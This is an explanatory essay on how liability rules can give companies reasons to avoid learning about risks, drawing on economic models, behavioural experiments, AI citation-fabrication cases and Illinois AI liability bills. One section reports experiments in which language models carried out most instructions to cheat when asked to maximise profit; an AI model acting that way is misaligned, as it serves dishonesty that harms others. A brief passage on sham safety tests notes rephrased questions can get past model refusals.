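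One alternative is what Shavell called a "complete" negligence rule, under which a company that fails to inform itself is negligent however carefully it behaves otherwise. Another rule holds a company responsible for what it would have learned by investigating, but only if investigating was worth the cost. In Bajtelsmit and Thistle's model, learning never makes a company worse off under this second rule, even if it has insurance. A duty to investigate red flags is a rough practical version of that rule, because a specific warning usually makes an investigation worth its cost.

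These results rest on strong assumptions. In the 1992 articles, companies care only about their average costs and have no insurance. Bajtelsmit and Thistle assume that courts make no mistakes about how careful a company was, and that information is free and perfectly accurate, whereas an audit of 500 reports gives only a rough estimate. They expect inaccurate information to be worth less to companies and court errors to weaken the incentives further. The most robust lesson is that a company has a reason to stay ignorant if ignorance lowers the standard it has to meet.

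### Insurance against what an audit might find

Insurance can discourage learning under strict liability, where a company is liable regardless of what it knows. Suppose the possible error rates are still 0.5% and 3%, and an insurer charges a premium equal to the damages it expects to pay. A company that doesn't know its error rate pays $1.75 per report, or $175,000 a year, and bears no further risk. If it audits and finds the low rate, its premium falls to $50,000. If it finds the high rate, it spends $150,000 on checking and $60,000 on insurance, for a total of $210,000.

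The audit reduces the company's average cost from $175,000 to $130,000, but it replaces a fixed cost with one that could be either $50,000 or $210,000. Insurance economists call this classification risk, the risk of discovering that you belong to an expensive group. A company would refuse the audit if it disliked this risk enough to give up an average saving of $45,000 to avoid it. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that this can happen under strict liability only if insurance is available, because an uninsured company already bears the risk that its errors will turn out to be expensive.

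A large company probably wouldn't give up $45,000 to avoid a gamble of this size. A small firm might, and so might a manager who has to explain a cost overrun. Insurers could also remove the problem with a policy that Bajtelsmit and Thistle describe. In this example, it would charge the company $130,000 whatever the audit found and refund the $150,000 cost of checking if the error rate was high. The company would then pay $130,000 in either case, so the cost of a bad result would no longer deter it from auditing. It would have to buy the policy before the audit, since a company that already knew its rate was low would refuse to pay so much. The insurer would also have to be able to verify that the company had done the checks it was refunding.

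Many liability policies exclude deliberate wrongdoing, which gives an insured company another reason to prefer a finding of carelessness to a finding of knowledge. A fully insured company might pay nothing for an error it didn't know about but the full cost of an error it knew about. The models don't include this effect, but it could matter more than classification risk.

### A duty to disclose what you know

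A law can also make knowledge a disadvantage by requiring companies to publish it. A company must then announce any bad test results, which it can avoid by never testing. This duty is another form of knowledge standard, and *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) examines how much testing it discourages.

In one model, each firm sells a product that does an unknown amount of harm, and it can pay to find out how much. Customers pay less for a product they think is harmful. If disclosure is voluntary, a firm with good results publishes them and a firm with bad results keeps quiet. Customers are suspicious of silence, but they can't tell a firm with bad results from one that never tested. If disclosure is mandatory, firms with bad results can no longer pass as untested, so testing becomes less valuable to firms.

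Testing can be less valuable to a firm and still have some value. In one of Polinsky and Shavell's numerical examples, a product costs nothing to make. Nine in ten customers value it at $5, and the rest value it at $7. It has an 80% chance of doing $4 of harm and a 20% chance of doing $6, for an average of $4.40. A firm that hasn't tested the product charges 60 cents, the most that the $5 customers will pay after allowing for the average harm, and earns that amount per customer.

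Suppose the firm tests under a duty to disclose. If the harm is $4, it can raise its price to $1 and still sell to everyone. If the harm is $6, only the $7 customers will buy, also at $1, and the firm earns 10 cents per potential customer. On average it earns 0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × $0.10 = 82 cents, so the test is worth 22 cents to it. If it could hide a bad result among many untested firms, it would earn about 60 cents in the bad case instead of 10, and the test would be worth about 32 cents. The duty to disclose therefore reduces the value of testing by about a third, but a firm whose test costs 20 cents would still run it.

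Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Customers learn about every bad result that firms find when disclosure is mandatory, but firms run more tests when it is voluntary, so customers hear about more of the products that turn out to be unusually safe. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition that determines which effect is larger. Either system can also be better when firms are liable for negligence, because customers still bear the harm that occurs despite a firm's reasonable care. Under strict liability, the two systems are equivalent, because customers know the firm will compensate them and so don't care how risky the product is.

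The model applies best to a vendor that sells AI systems to informed business customers. It applies less well to the tenant reports, because the applicants harmed by errors aren't the buyers. The model also assumes that the government can at least sometimes find out whether a firm has test results. Polinsky and Shavell justify this assumption by noting that the government can compel testimony and issue subpoenas. If the government could never find out, a firm might test, hide the bad results and claim that it had never tested.

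If regulators could require exactly the right tests, a duty to disclose would have no harmful effect on testing. Polinsky and Shavell note that existing test requirements are narrower. American bicycle makers, for example, have to test their brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. The maker still decides whether to do any testing beyond what is required.

### Policing that raises a company's own liability

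The models so far treat the company as one decision-maker, but many of its errors come from employees who break its rules. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman 1997) examines how the law should treat a company in that position, and distinguishes preventive measures from policing measures. A preventive measure makes misconduct harder or less profitable, such as software that blocks the screening company's reviewers from approving a report until they have opened the court file. A policing measure, such as auditing approved reports or notifying the authorities, makes wrongdoers more likely to be punished. Policing deters employees, but it can also expose the company to punishment for misconduct that still occurs.

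Suppose reviewers falsify 100 approvals a year to meet their quotas. Each causes $1,000 of harm, the authorities discover 10% of them, and the company is fined $10,000 for each one discovered. Its expected fines are 100 × 10% × $10,000 = $100,000, which equals the total harm. The company then starts auditing and reporting what it finds. Falsified approvals fall to 60, but the authorities learn about 40% of them, so the expected fines rise to 60 × 40% × $10,000 = $240,000. The audits prevent $40,000 of harm but add $140,000 in expected fines on top of their own cost, so the company would save money by stopping them.

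The company in this example is strictly liable for its employees, so nobody has to prove what it knew. The audits hurt it because they provide evidence, which they would do under any standard of fault. Replacing a knowledge standard with strict liability therefore wouldn't remove every reason to avoid looking for violations, at least where the authorities would otherwise miss most of them. The problem is smaller for preventive measures, which reduce misconduct without making the remaining misconduct easier to discover.

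Arlen and Kraakman propose high penalties, with a large reduction for companies that police themselves properly. The reduced penalty should equal the harm divided by the chance of detection. In this example, a company that audits and reports would pay $1,000/40% = $2,500 for each violation discovered, and its expected fines would be 60 × 40% × $2,500 = $60,000. That is $40,000 less than before, which equals the harm the audits prevent. So the company would run the audits whenever they cost less than $40,000, which is also when they are worthwhile for society.

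Arlen and Kraakman would still make a company that polices itself well pay something. A company that paid nothing would ignore the remaining $60,000 of harm when deciding how much business to do, and might expand a line of work that does more harm than good. By the end of 1996, at least 18 American states had created some privilege for environmental audits, and some gave immunity to companies that disclosed and corrected the violations they found. The federal sentencing guidelines of 1991 instead reduced fines for companies with compliance programs. They concluded that neither approach gave companies adequate incentives to monitor, investigate and report.

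The reduction must be large to offset the fines for additional violations that audits uncover. In the example, audits raise the expected number of discovered violations from 10 to 24, so the fine for each would have to fall by about 58% for the company to break even, without counting the cost of the audits. The False Claims Act's reduction from triple to double damages is only a third. With that reduction, the company's expected fines would still rise from $100,000 to $160,000 if it began auditing and reporting violations.

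## How people and organizations respond to these rules

The economic models predict that a company will refuse even a free audit if the result would make it more likely to be held liable. The evidence on whether people and companies behave this way is uneven. Experiments can isolate fairly well why individuals avoid information, but they rarely include an organization or a legal rule. Field records include both, but they usually fit several explanations.

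### Avoiding free information

*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 56 results from experiments on willful ignorance, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. In the classic version, a participant chooses between $6 and $5 for herself. Her choice also gives a stranger either $1 or $5, and she can find out which option is better for the stranger only by clicking a button, which is free. Across the experiments, 40% of participants avoided the information, and altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when everyone received it.

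Some of these people wanted an excuse, while others may not have cared about the stranger. In two studies described by the British Psychological Society, participants were offered the information only after they had revealed how altruistic they were, when ignorance could no longer serve as an excuse, and 80% were willing to look. This suggests that perhaps half of the 40% had been looking for an excuse, though comparing different studies gives only a rough estimate.

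Nobody could sue the participants, so the law didn't cause their ignorance. A manager at the screening company who would feel obliged to correct any error they found in Maria Lopez's report has a similar personal reason not to open the court file. Replacing a knowledge standard with strict liability wouldn't remove that reason. But the participants decided alone, with only a few dollars at stake, while a company can employ people to check reports against court files.

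*Willful Ignorance and Moral Behavior* found the same habit outside the laboratory. Ignorance about farming practices led people to eat more intensively farmed meat at university canteens. Those who preferred to avoid the evidence responded particularly strongly when they saw it, but the effect vanished within two weeks. If managers are similar, a single alarming audit would change their behavior much less than regular audits would.

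### Loan officers who skip the explanation

In *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026), the economist Alex Chan describes an experiment that comes closer to office work, because some participants had a stake in their employer's results. All participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender making real $10,000 loans. An AI system rated one borrower as low risk and another as high risk. Participants could look at the ratings, and many could also see an explanation, which might reveal that race or gender had played a part. *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, reports that about 80% looked at the ratings but only about 45% looked at the explanations.

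Chan paid some participants a fixed bonus of $0.50 and promised others $1 if the loan was repaid. The second group was more eager to see the ratings but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanations, according to Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*. This gap almost disappeared when Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, so participants were avoiding demographic information in particular. They had some reason to, since people who learned that the AI penalized non-White or female borrowers were more likely to override its profitable recommendation.

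An employer could therefore use bonuses to encourage ignorance without telling anyone not to look. But the 8.8-point effect is modest, given how many people on fixed pay also skipped the explanation.

Chan's second experiment suggests that some people who avoided the AI's explanation misjudged its value. Participants considered a loan that the AI had labeled high risk, perhaps because the borrower had been out of work for two years, and said what they would pay to learn whether that was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent those years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more useful, because if the gap was the reason for the label, the label was probably wrong. Yet the amount they offered fell by 25.6%, and it rose only when Chan guided them through the reasoning. Punishing deliberate avoidance would do little about this mistake, but training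 might help.

Paying for accuracy seems to work better than paying for loan repayments. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people paid for correct answers relied less on AI advice and got more answers right. Strict liability and negligence depend on this response, but the paid participants were still less willing to admit uncertainty than people without AI advice.

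### Telling a machine to maximize profit

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes 13 experiments, most of which used a task that rewards lying. A participant rolls a die in private ten times and earns one cent for each point she reports. Honest reports earn about 35 cents on average, while falsely reporting ten sixes earns 60.

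In the first study, which had 597 participants, 95% of those who reported their own rolls were honest. The others had to delegate the reporting to a machine. Honesty fell to about 75% among people who wrote a rule for each possible roll, and to about 50% among those who chose example data to train the machine. Only about 15% of those who set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" chose complete honesty. A second study let people choose whether to delegate and found nearly the same rates among those who delegated.

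The vaguer methods let people obtain false reports without asking for them, but those people can still know what the machine will do. When Köbis and colleagues showed the training data to a separate group, most correctly predicted the machine's behavior. A billing manager who sets her software to maximize revenue may similarly know what it will do. A court could infer that knowledge from the setting she chose. Köbis and colleagues also note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people.

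Participants who wrote instructions in ordinary language asked for about as much cheating from humans as from machines in the die game. In a tax game, they wanted machines to declare a slightly smaller share of income than humans (82.9% against 85.0%). Humans and machines differed much more in how often they obeyed. Humans carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models carried out about 95% of them in the die game and 60% in the tax game. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so current systems may behave differently.

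The sums were tiny and nobody faced a legal penalty, so the experiments don't test any liability rule. They do suggest that a company that replaces its clerks with software loses some people who would have refused a dishonest instruction. It also loses witnesses, whose knowledge a court could have attributed to the company.

### Blaming the doctor who disagrees

To encourage verification, liability should not punish reviewers for disagreeing with the AI. Researchers have tested whether it does mostly with hypothetical malpractice cases, in which liability depends on negligence rather than knowledge.

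Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 mock jurors. In one scenario, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. When no AI was involved, 56% of participants sided with the patient. That share fell to half when an AI system had also missed the bleeding, and rose to nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it and the radiologist disagreed.

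When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleeding, telling participants how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to a third. A hospital can give jurors that figure only if somebody has measured it. In this situation, testing protects the defendant, contrary to the argument that the law rewards ignorance.

Jurors were also less likely to fault a radiologist who had read the scan twice. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, a March 2026 account of a study with 282 participants, describes a case in which an AI system correctly flagged a scan but the radiologist saw no bleeding. Nearly 75% of participants found that he had breached the duty of care if he had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it. That fell to 53% if he had also read it before seeing the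 AI's answer, even though he missed the bleeding both times.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) gave 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians a case about chemotherapy doses and asked them to rate how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a seven-point scale. Americans gave an average of 5.45 to a doctor who accepted the AI's recommendation of a standard dose and 4.74 to one who rejected it. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, accepting it scored 5.16 and rejecting it 5.03, a difference that could easily be chance. Respondents therefore didn't clearly favor a doctor who overruled the AI to give standard treatment. Every average was above the middle of the scale, so respondents didn't generally regard overruling the AI as unreasonable.

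These results give doctors a reason to agree with an AI system when they privately doubt it, which would make their review nominal. One of the radiology researchers, Grayson Baird, warns that patients would then undergo unnecessary tests. But the studies measured people's opinions of short written cases in which harm had already occurred, not whether doctors or hospitals had changed their behavior.

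### Counting fake citations

The best field record of unchecked AI output comes from court filings. *Mata v. Avianca* became a famous warning to lawyers in 2023, and the researcher Damien Charlotin has since built a public database of decisions about AI-invented material in filings. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the worldwide total at 712 in December 2025, and Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) put it at 2,334 by late November 2026.

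The legal data company Vaquill (2026) counted 4 American entries involving lawyers from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to October 12. Canadian decisions rose similarly, from 7 in 2024 to 80 in 2025 and 51 by mid-April 2026, according to National Magazine (2026).

A rise in the number of filings with fake cases doesn't by itself show that sanctions don't work, because the number of AI-assisted filings was growing too. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Suppose lawyers file 1,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year and 5% contain a fake case, then file 10,000 the next year and only 2% do. The number of bad briefs rises from 50 to 200, even though each brief is much less likely to contain a fake case.

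Detection has probably changed as well, since judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) points out that the record includes only cases where someone was caught and the court reported it. About 60% of the American cases involved people representing themselves. They have no law license to lose and may never have heard of *Mata*, so their mistakes are weak evidence about whether professional discipline works.

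The number of new cases is now falling. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by late November. In February the Fifth Circuit had written that the problem "shows no sign of abating". Charlotin mostly credits better AI tools for the decline, so it isn't good evidence that sanctions work. Part of the decline may also disappear as he finds more decisions. He seems to have added many older decisions late, since the 2026 cases and the earlier total of 712 add up to 2,102, about 230 fewer than the current total.

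Stanford CIS, a technology law center, examined 114 American cases involving lawyers and found that 90% of the firms were small or solo practices. Larger firms may check more carefully, or they may catch their mistakes before a judge writes about them. Comparing them would require the number of AI-assisted filings from each type of firm, which nobody has.

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports a survey of 380 Indian law students in which those who had encountered fabricated citations said they checked more often. The bad experience may have taught them to check, but students who check more also find more fabrications, so the cause could run the other way.

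### A duty to inquire and a finding of bad faith

Some sanctions have been severe. The National Law Review reports that one judge entered a default judgment against a client whose lawyer kept filing unchecked AI material despite court orders and warnings. But Vaquill found a professional sanction in only 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. It found a dollar amount in 158, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000, including awards of legal fees. For many lawyers, being named in a public order is probably worse than the typical payment.

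Legal rules differ in what must be proved. Under Rule 11 of the federal civil rules, signing a filing certifies that the signer has made a reasonable inquiry, and *Gentry v. Thompson* (2026) confirms that courts judge this objectively. A lawyer who cites cases without opening them can therefore break the rule even if she sincerely believes they exist.

Sincere belief matters much more when a court requires bad faith to impose sanctions. In *United States v. Cohen*, a judge declined to impose sanctions because bad faith hadn't been established (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026, *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*). In *Johnson v. Dunn*, by contrast, a judge relied on the court's inherent authority and found three lawyers' conduct "tantamount to bad faith" after they submitted motions with five invented citations (EDRM, *Reasonable or Overreach?*).

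Even appeals courts don't always require bad faith to sanction lawyers. The law firm Kegler Brown compares two federal appeals courts that didn't. The Sixth Circuit took away the lawyers' fees and removed them from the case, while the Seventh Circuit only admonished a lawyer who had made fewer errors and accepted responsibility.

Researchers would ideally compare how often lawyers check their citations under each standard, but this is difficult because the same filing can fall under both. The objective test applies if the opposing side asks for sanctions under Rule 11, but some courts require bad faith if the judge raises the issue. A lawyer can't know in advance who will spot a fake case, so she should prepare for the objective test.

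The practical difference between the standards has also shrunk. Lawyers in the early cases often said they hadn't known that AI could invent court decisions. Restrepo and colleagues note that ethics guidance since 2024 has substantially weakened this defense. A lawyer can still honestly believe that a particular citation is real, but she can hardly claim not to know about the risk.

Courts reward candor after a mistake. According to Vaquill, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 and said she would probably have received a lesser sanction if she had been more forthcoming. This gives lawyers a reason to investigate a complaint about a filing quickly, even when they had little reason to check the filing beforehand.

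### New York City's missing hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year and the employer has publicly posted a summary of the results. If a tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, for example, women's impact ratio in the summary would be 21/30, or 0.70. Federal agencies have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign of discrimination.

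Few employers seem to have posted audit reports or the required notices to applicants. For the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13.

One explanation is that employers fear what an audit would reveal. A rejected applicant could use a bad ratio as evidence in a discrimination suit, while the fine for a first violation of the audit law is at most $500. Later violations cost up to $1,500 each, and each day of use can count as a separate violation, so the total could be large if the city enforced the law vigorously.

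New York's state comptroller reported in December 2025 that New York City had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, but state auditors looking at the same companies found at least 17 possible cases. An employer facing so little enforcement might skip the audit simply to save money, even if it expected a perfect result.

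The law may also not apply to many employers. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether their tools do. A company whose recruiters can overrule the software may conclude that it needs no audit. Wright and colleagues therefore couldn't treat a missing report as proof of a violation, and they called this situation "null compliance".

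Auditors have told researchers that some employers paid for an audit and then didn't post it. These cases are the most informative because the employers had already borne the cost, and they support the idea that employers feared the results. But they are anecdotes, and there is no reliable count. They also don't show that a knowledge standard was responsible. American discrimination law can make an employer liable for a hiring tool's unequal effects without proof that it knew about them, and a posted audit would make those effects easier to prove.

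### Keeping risks out of writing

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, has described companies avoiding written discussion of AI risks because an opponent in a lawsuit can demand the documents through discovery. His account is plausible but informal, and it can't show how common the practice is. A company might also avoid written discussion because it fears leaks to journalists or competitors.

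Court records show that large technology companies sometimes behave this way. In the federal antitrust case over Google's search business, Judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that Google had trained employees to avoid certain antitrust terms in writing and had let many internal chats be deleted after 24 hours. This made it harder to prove what the company knew, but its employees still had the knowledge. Refusing to do the research at all is worse for safety, because then nobody learns about the danger.

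Product litigation has also exposed lawyers' concerns about companies' internal research. In the early 1980s Victor DeNoble, a scientist at the tobacco company Philip Morris, found that rats would press a lever to receive nicotine. A lawyer's memo warned that such research threatened the industry's position in lawsuits, and the company closed his laboratory in 1984. In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., ruled that Meta couldn't use attorney-client privilege to withhold messages in which its lawyers had advised researchers studying teenagers to limit or remove findings. Meta said that no findings had been deleted.

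These cases are much firmer evidence than Casper's account because judges and opposing lawyers could examine the documents. But they are an unrepresentative sample. We know about them because the companies left enough evidence to be caught, and research that a cautious lawyer stops before it begins may leave none. The sample also omits the many companies that kept testing because they wanted safer products.

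Cybersecurity offers better evidence about a whole industry. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, draws on interviews with more than 60 people, including lawyers, insurers and the technical investigators who work out how a hacker got in. Courts had ordered several companies, including the bank Capital One, to give plaintiffs their investigators' reports. Lawyers responded by telling investigators to leave out recommendations or to write no report at all, and by restricting who could see the findings. As a result, the people responsible for preventing further attacks could learn less from each breach.

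This interview evidence comes closest to showing that organizations avoid knowledge because of liability, though interviews can't show how many later attacks better reports would have prevented. It also doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge standards, since plaintiffs can use the same report to prove negligence.

Insurers could give companies a reason to investigate. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured technical report before settling a major claim involving AI. A company would then lose money by refusing to investigate. It would still worry about having to give the report to plaintiffs, so the requirement would work better if the report had some legal protection. For now, Trout and colleagues find that most of the risk from AI agents falls under ordinary policies whose prices don't reflect it,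 so a company that checks its AI carefully probably pays the same premium as one that doesn't.

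## Knowledge standards in liability rules for AI safety

AI developers have more reason than most companies to investigate their own products. Before releasing a model, a developer may test whether it can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. After release, the developer collects incident reports and looks for users who seem to be planning violence. This work makes disasters less likely, but it also leaves records of what the developer knew. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) warned that fear of liability could discourage AI companies from investigating and documenting risks, since a plaintiff might use the records to prove negligence.

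The worst harms a developer can cause are also much rarer and larger than a false tenant report. The screening company can count its errors in a sample of 500, but catastrophes are too rare to measure this way. A developer has to infer the danger from tests, and one alarming result may be the only warning it gets.

### Public warnings and flagged users

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a San Francisco court under California's Unfair Competition Law. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs cite the companies' own acknowledgments that their technology could someday destroy humanity. No defendant had responded when Bot Mutiny published *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic,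 Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) the next day.

Claims under that law generally don't require scienter (a guilty state of mind), so the plaintiffs don't need the warnings to prove it. The warnings instead help them argue that the danger is serious and that the companies could foresee it, as they could in an ordinary negligence suit. Courts often excuse a company when a third party misuses its product in an unforeseeable way, but van der Merwe and colleagues expect developers who have publicly acknowledged misuse to have more trouble using that defense.

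An executive who keeps quiet therefore gives plaintiffs less to quote, but the benefit is probably small when independent researchers have published the same warnings. A general warning also proves little about any particular model. A chief executive who says that AI could be catastrophic is much like the screening company's managers, who know that some of their reports are wrong. An internal test in which one model gave usable instructions for growing a pathogen is a red flag, like the audit of the county without dates of birth. Courts that treated the general warning and the test result alike would punish candor and learn little about who had taken an unreasonable risk.

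Monitoring users can give a company knowledge about a single person. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. OpenAI had first flagged the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT in June 2025 but had not alerted the police, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). Survivors and others have since sued in California, and Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* counts 37 claims. Some allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). The province filed its own suit in September. Proctor (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge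 shooting* that OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the survivors' and families' suits, arguing that any case belongs in British Columbia. The California court may therefore never decide what OpenAI should have done with the information.

American law usually doesn't require anyone to warn others about a stranger's plans. California's best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), in which the state's supreme court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect a potential victim if the therapist determines, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger. Whether a chatbot company has a similar duty is an open question.

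How much a flag reveals also matters. Suppose a chatbot has ten million users, of whom 20 are planning an attack. An automatic monitor flags 18 of the 20, along with one in every 10,000 other users. Fewer than 2% of the roughly 1,018 flagged users are dangerous, so a flag alone is far from knowledge that a user is planning an attack. If employees then read the conversations and reduce the list to 50 users, including 15 of the attackers, their recommendation to call the police is much stronger evidence. The Tumbler Ridge allegations are serious because they describe people who had read a specific user's conversations and asked for action.

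If liability depended only on what monitoring revealed, a developer could avoid it by not monitoring. *Tarasoff* reduces this incentive for therapists by also covering dangers they "should have determined." Applying the same standard to chatbots would in effect require developers to search through private conversations. It might also lead them to report far too many users, because a missed attacker could cost a developer millions, while a false report to the police would usually cost it very little.

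### The shield in Illinois SB 3444

Illinois legislators considered a bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), that would have made a developer's liability for the largest disasters depend on its state of mind. The bill, which OpenAI supported, applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million of computing. Such a developer would not be liable for a "critical harm" if it had met certain publication requirements and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

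A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a model caused or materially enabled. The harm must occur through either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model, with no meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it, such as hacking a hospital.

Smaller disasters would remain under ordinary law, so the shield could have the odd effect of eliminating a developer's liability once its carelessness caused enough harm. Suppose a developer carelessly releases a model that helps someone make a nerve agent, and each seriously injured victim is owed $5 million. The developer could owe $495 million for negligence if there were 99 victims and little property damage, but nothing if there were 100 victims.

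There is still a serious case for narrow liability. A developer captures only part of the value that its models create for users, but a court could make it pay for all the harm. Jurors who have just heard about a hundred deaths may also find it hard to believe that the risk once looked small, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges and juries may lack the expertise to judge a developer's precautions. A recklessness standard would protect a developer that tested honestly, got an ambiguous result and made a defensible decision to release. That protection could even encourage testing, because the developer would have less reason to fear that a jury would treat every ambiguous result as proof of carelessness. OpenAI argues that the bill reduces the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology, as quoted in Munis (2026), *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's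 latest battleground*.

Opponents thought the developers were giving up too little. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and the law professor Gabriel Weil said it offered nearly total protection in exchange for a very weak publication requirement. Anat Lior, another law professor, told Munis that a defendant's state of mind typically doesn't matter when the activity is highly dangerous. Courts apply that rule to storing explosives, but they have been reluctant to extend it to new activities, so it isn't clear that they would apply it to AI development. The nuclear industry is a more useful comparison. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what a reactor operator can owe after an accident, but it also requires insurance so that there is money for the victims. SB 3444 doesn't require insurance or create a compensation fund.

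SB 3444's effect on testing depends on how easily courts would find recklessness. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of enabling a $20 billion disaster, an expected harm of $20 million. Thorough testing, with repairs to whatever it finds, would cost $5 million and cut the chance to one in 5,000, reducing expected harm to $4 million. The testing is worthwhile because it prevents $16 million of expected harm for $5 million. Under ordinary negligence, a developer that skipped it could expect to pay up to $20 million, so it would test. Under SB 3444, the developer's expected payment would be $20 million multiplied by the chance that a court found it reckless. Even if thorough testing shielded it from all liability, testing would save it money only if that chance exceeded 25%.

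The incentive gets worse if the developer expects a test to reveal a danger. If nobody can fix that danger, releasing the model after the test would look reckless, so the developer would have to delay the release or accept the liability. An easier test that finds nothing avoids both problems.

The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) has not become law. It went back to the Senate's Assignments committee on May 22, 2026, after several deadline extensions.

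### What a published safety report has to contain

To qualify for the shield, a developer would publish a safety protocol describing how it tests for critical harms, which results it would consider worrying and how it responds to them. When it released a model, it would also publish a report summarizing the test results. A developer that made up those results would not qualify, and a victim who could prove the fabrication would defeat the shield.

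But the bill sets no minimum standard for these protocols. A developer could write one that consists only of asking the model 20 questions about pathogens, follow it, and truthfully report that the model refused to answer. The developer would not have to try rephrasing the questions, which is one of the first things a determined user would do. It also would not have to hire outsiders, since the protocol only has to explain "whether and how" the developer uses them.

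The bill has two other gaps. First, to qualify for the shield, a developer need only have followed its protocol "prior to the release" of the model. The protocol must explain how the developer will monitor models that it deploys itself, but the developer would not lose the shield if it abandoned that monitoring the day after release. Second, a developer could skip both publications if it did not "reasonably foresee" any material difference in capabilities or risks between the new model and one it had already evaluated. Testing is the best way to discover such a difference, so a developer that tests the new model may lose an exemption it could have kept by not testing. The word "reasonably" would let a court reject an implausible claim that nothing had changed, but the court could do so only after a disaster had occurred.

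The bill doesn't define recklessness, and some of these problems would matter less if courts applied an objective test for it. Under a subjective test, a developer that asked 20 easy questions and believed the answers was merely careless. If the test were objective, omitting an evaluation that every competitor runs could itself be reckless, and the sham protocol would become evidence against the developer. A legislature that wanted such a shield could improve it considerably by adding an objective definition of recklessness.

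SB 3444 also offers a better route to the shield. Instead of relying only on its own publications, a developer with a similar protocol could agree to follow the safety requirements under the EU's AI Act, or let a federal agency access and evaluate its models. A developer would find it much harder to satisfy the agency with a sham test if the agency chose its own questions.

### SB 3261 and the law that Illinois passed

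Anthropic supported a rival bill, SB 3261, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. It would require developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety plan and comply with it. Unlike SB 3444, it would also require that the plan, if carried out successfully, prevent "unreasonable catastrophic risk". Developers could not deploy a model that posed such a risk, regardless of what they knew or intended. A plan built on 20 easy questions would not meet this standard if it left such a risk in place.

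The bill would require an outside audit every year. Auditors would report whether the developer had followed its plan and where the plan was too vague to judge. Reporting vague passages is valuable because a company can comply with a vague promise without doing much.

SB 3261 would require the largest chatbot providers to assess risks to children. Munis reports that the bill would make developers liable for harm to children, which goes further than the text. Only the state attorney general could enforce the bill, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation for a developer and $50,000 for a chatbot provider. A $1 million penalty wouldn't by itself persuade a company to spend $5 million on tests. But the bill would not shield anyone from ordinary lawsuits, and courts often treat the violation of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence. The penalty might therefore matter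 less than a plaintiff's use of the violation as evidence.

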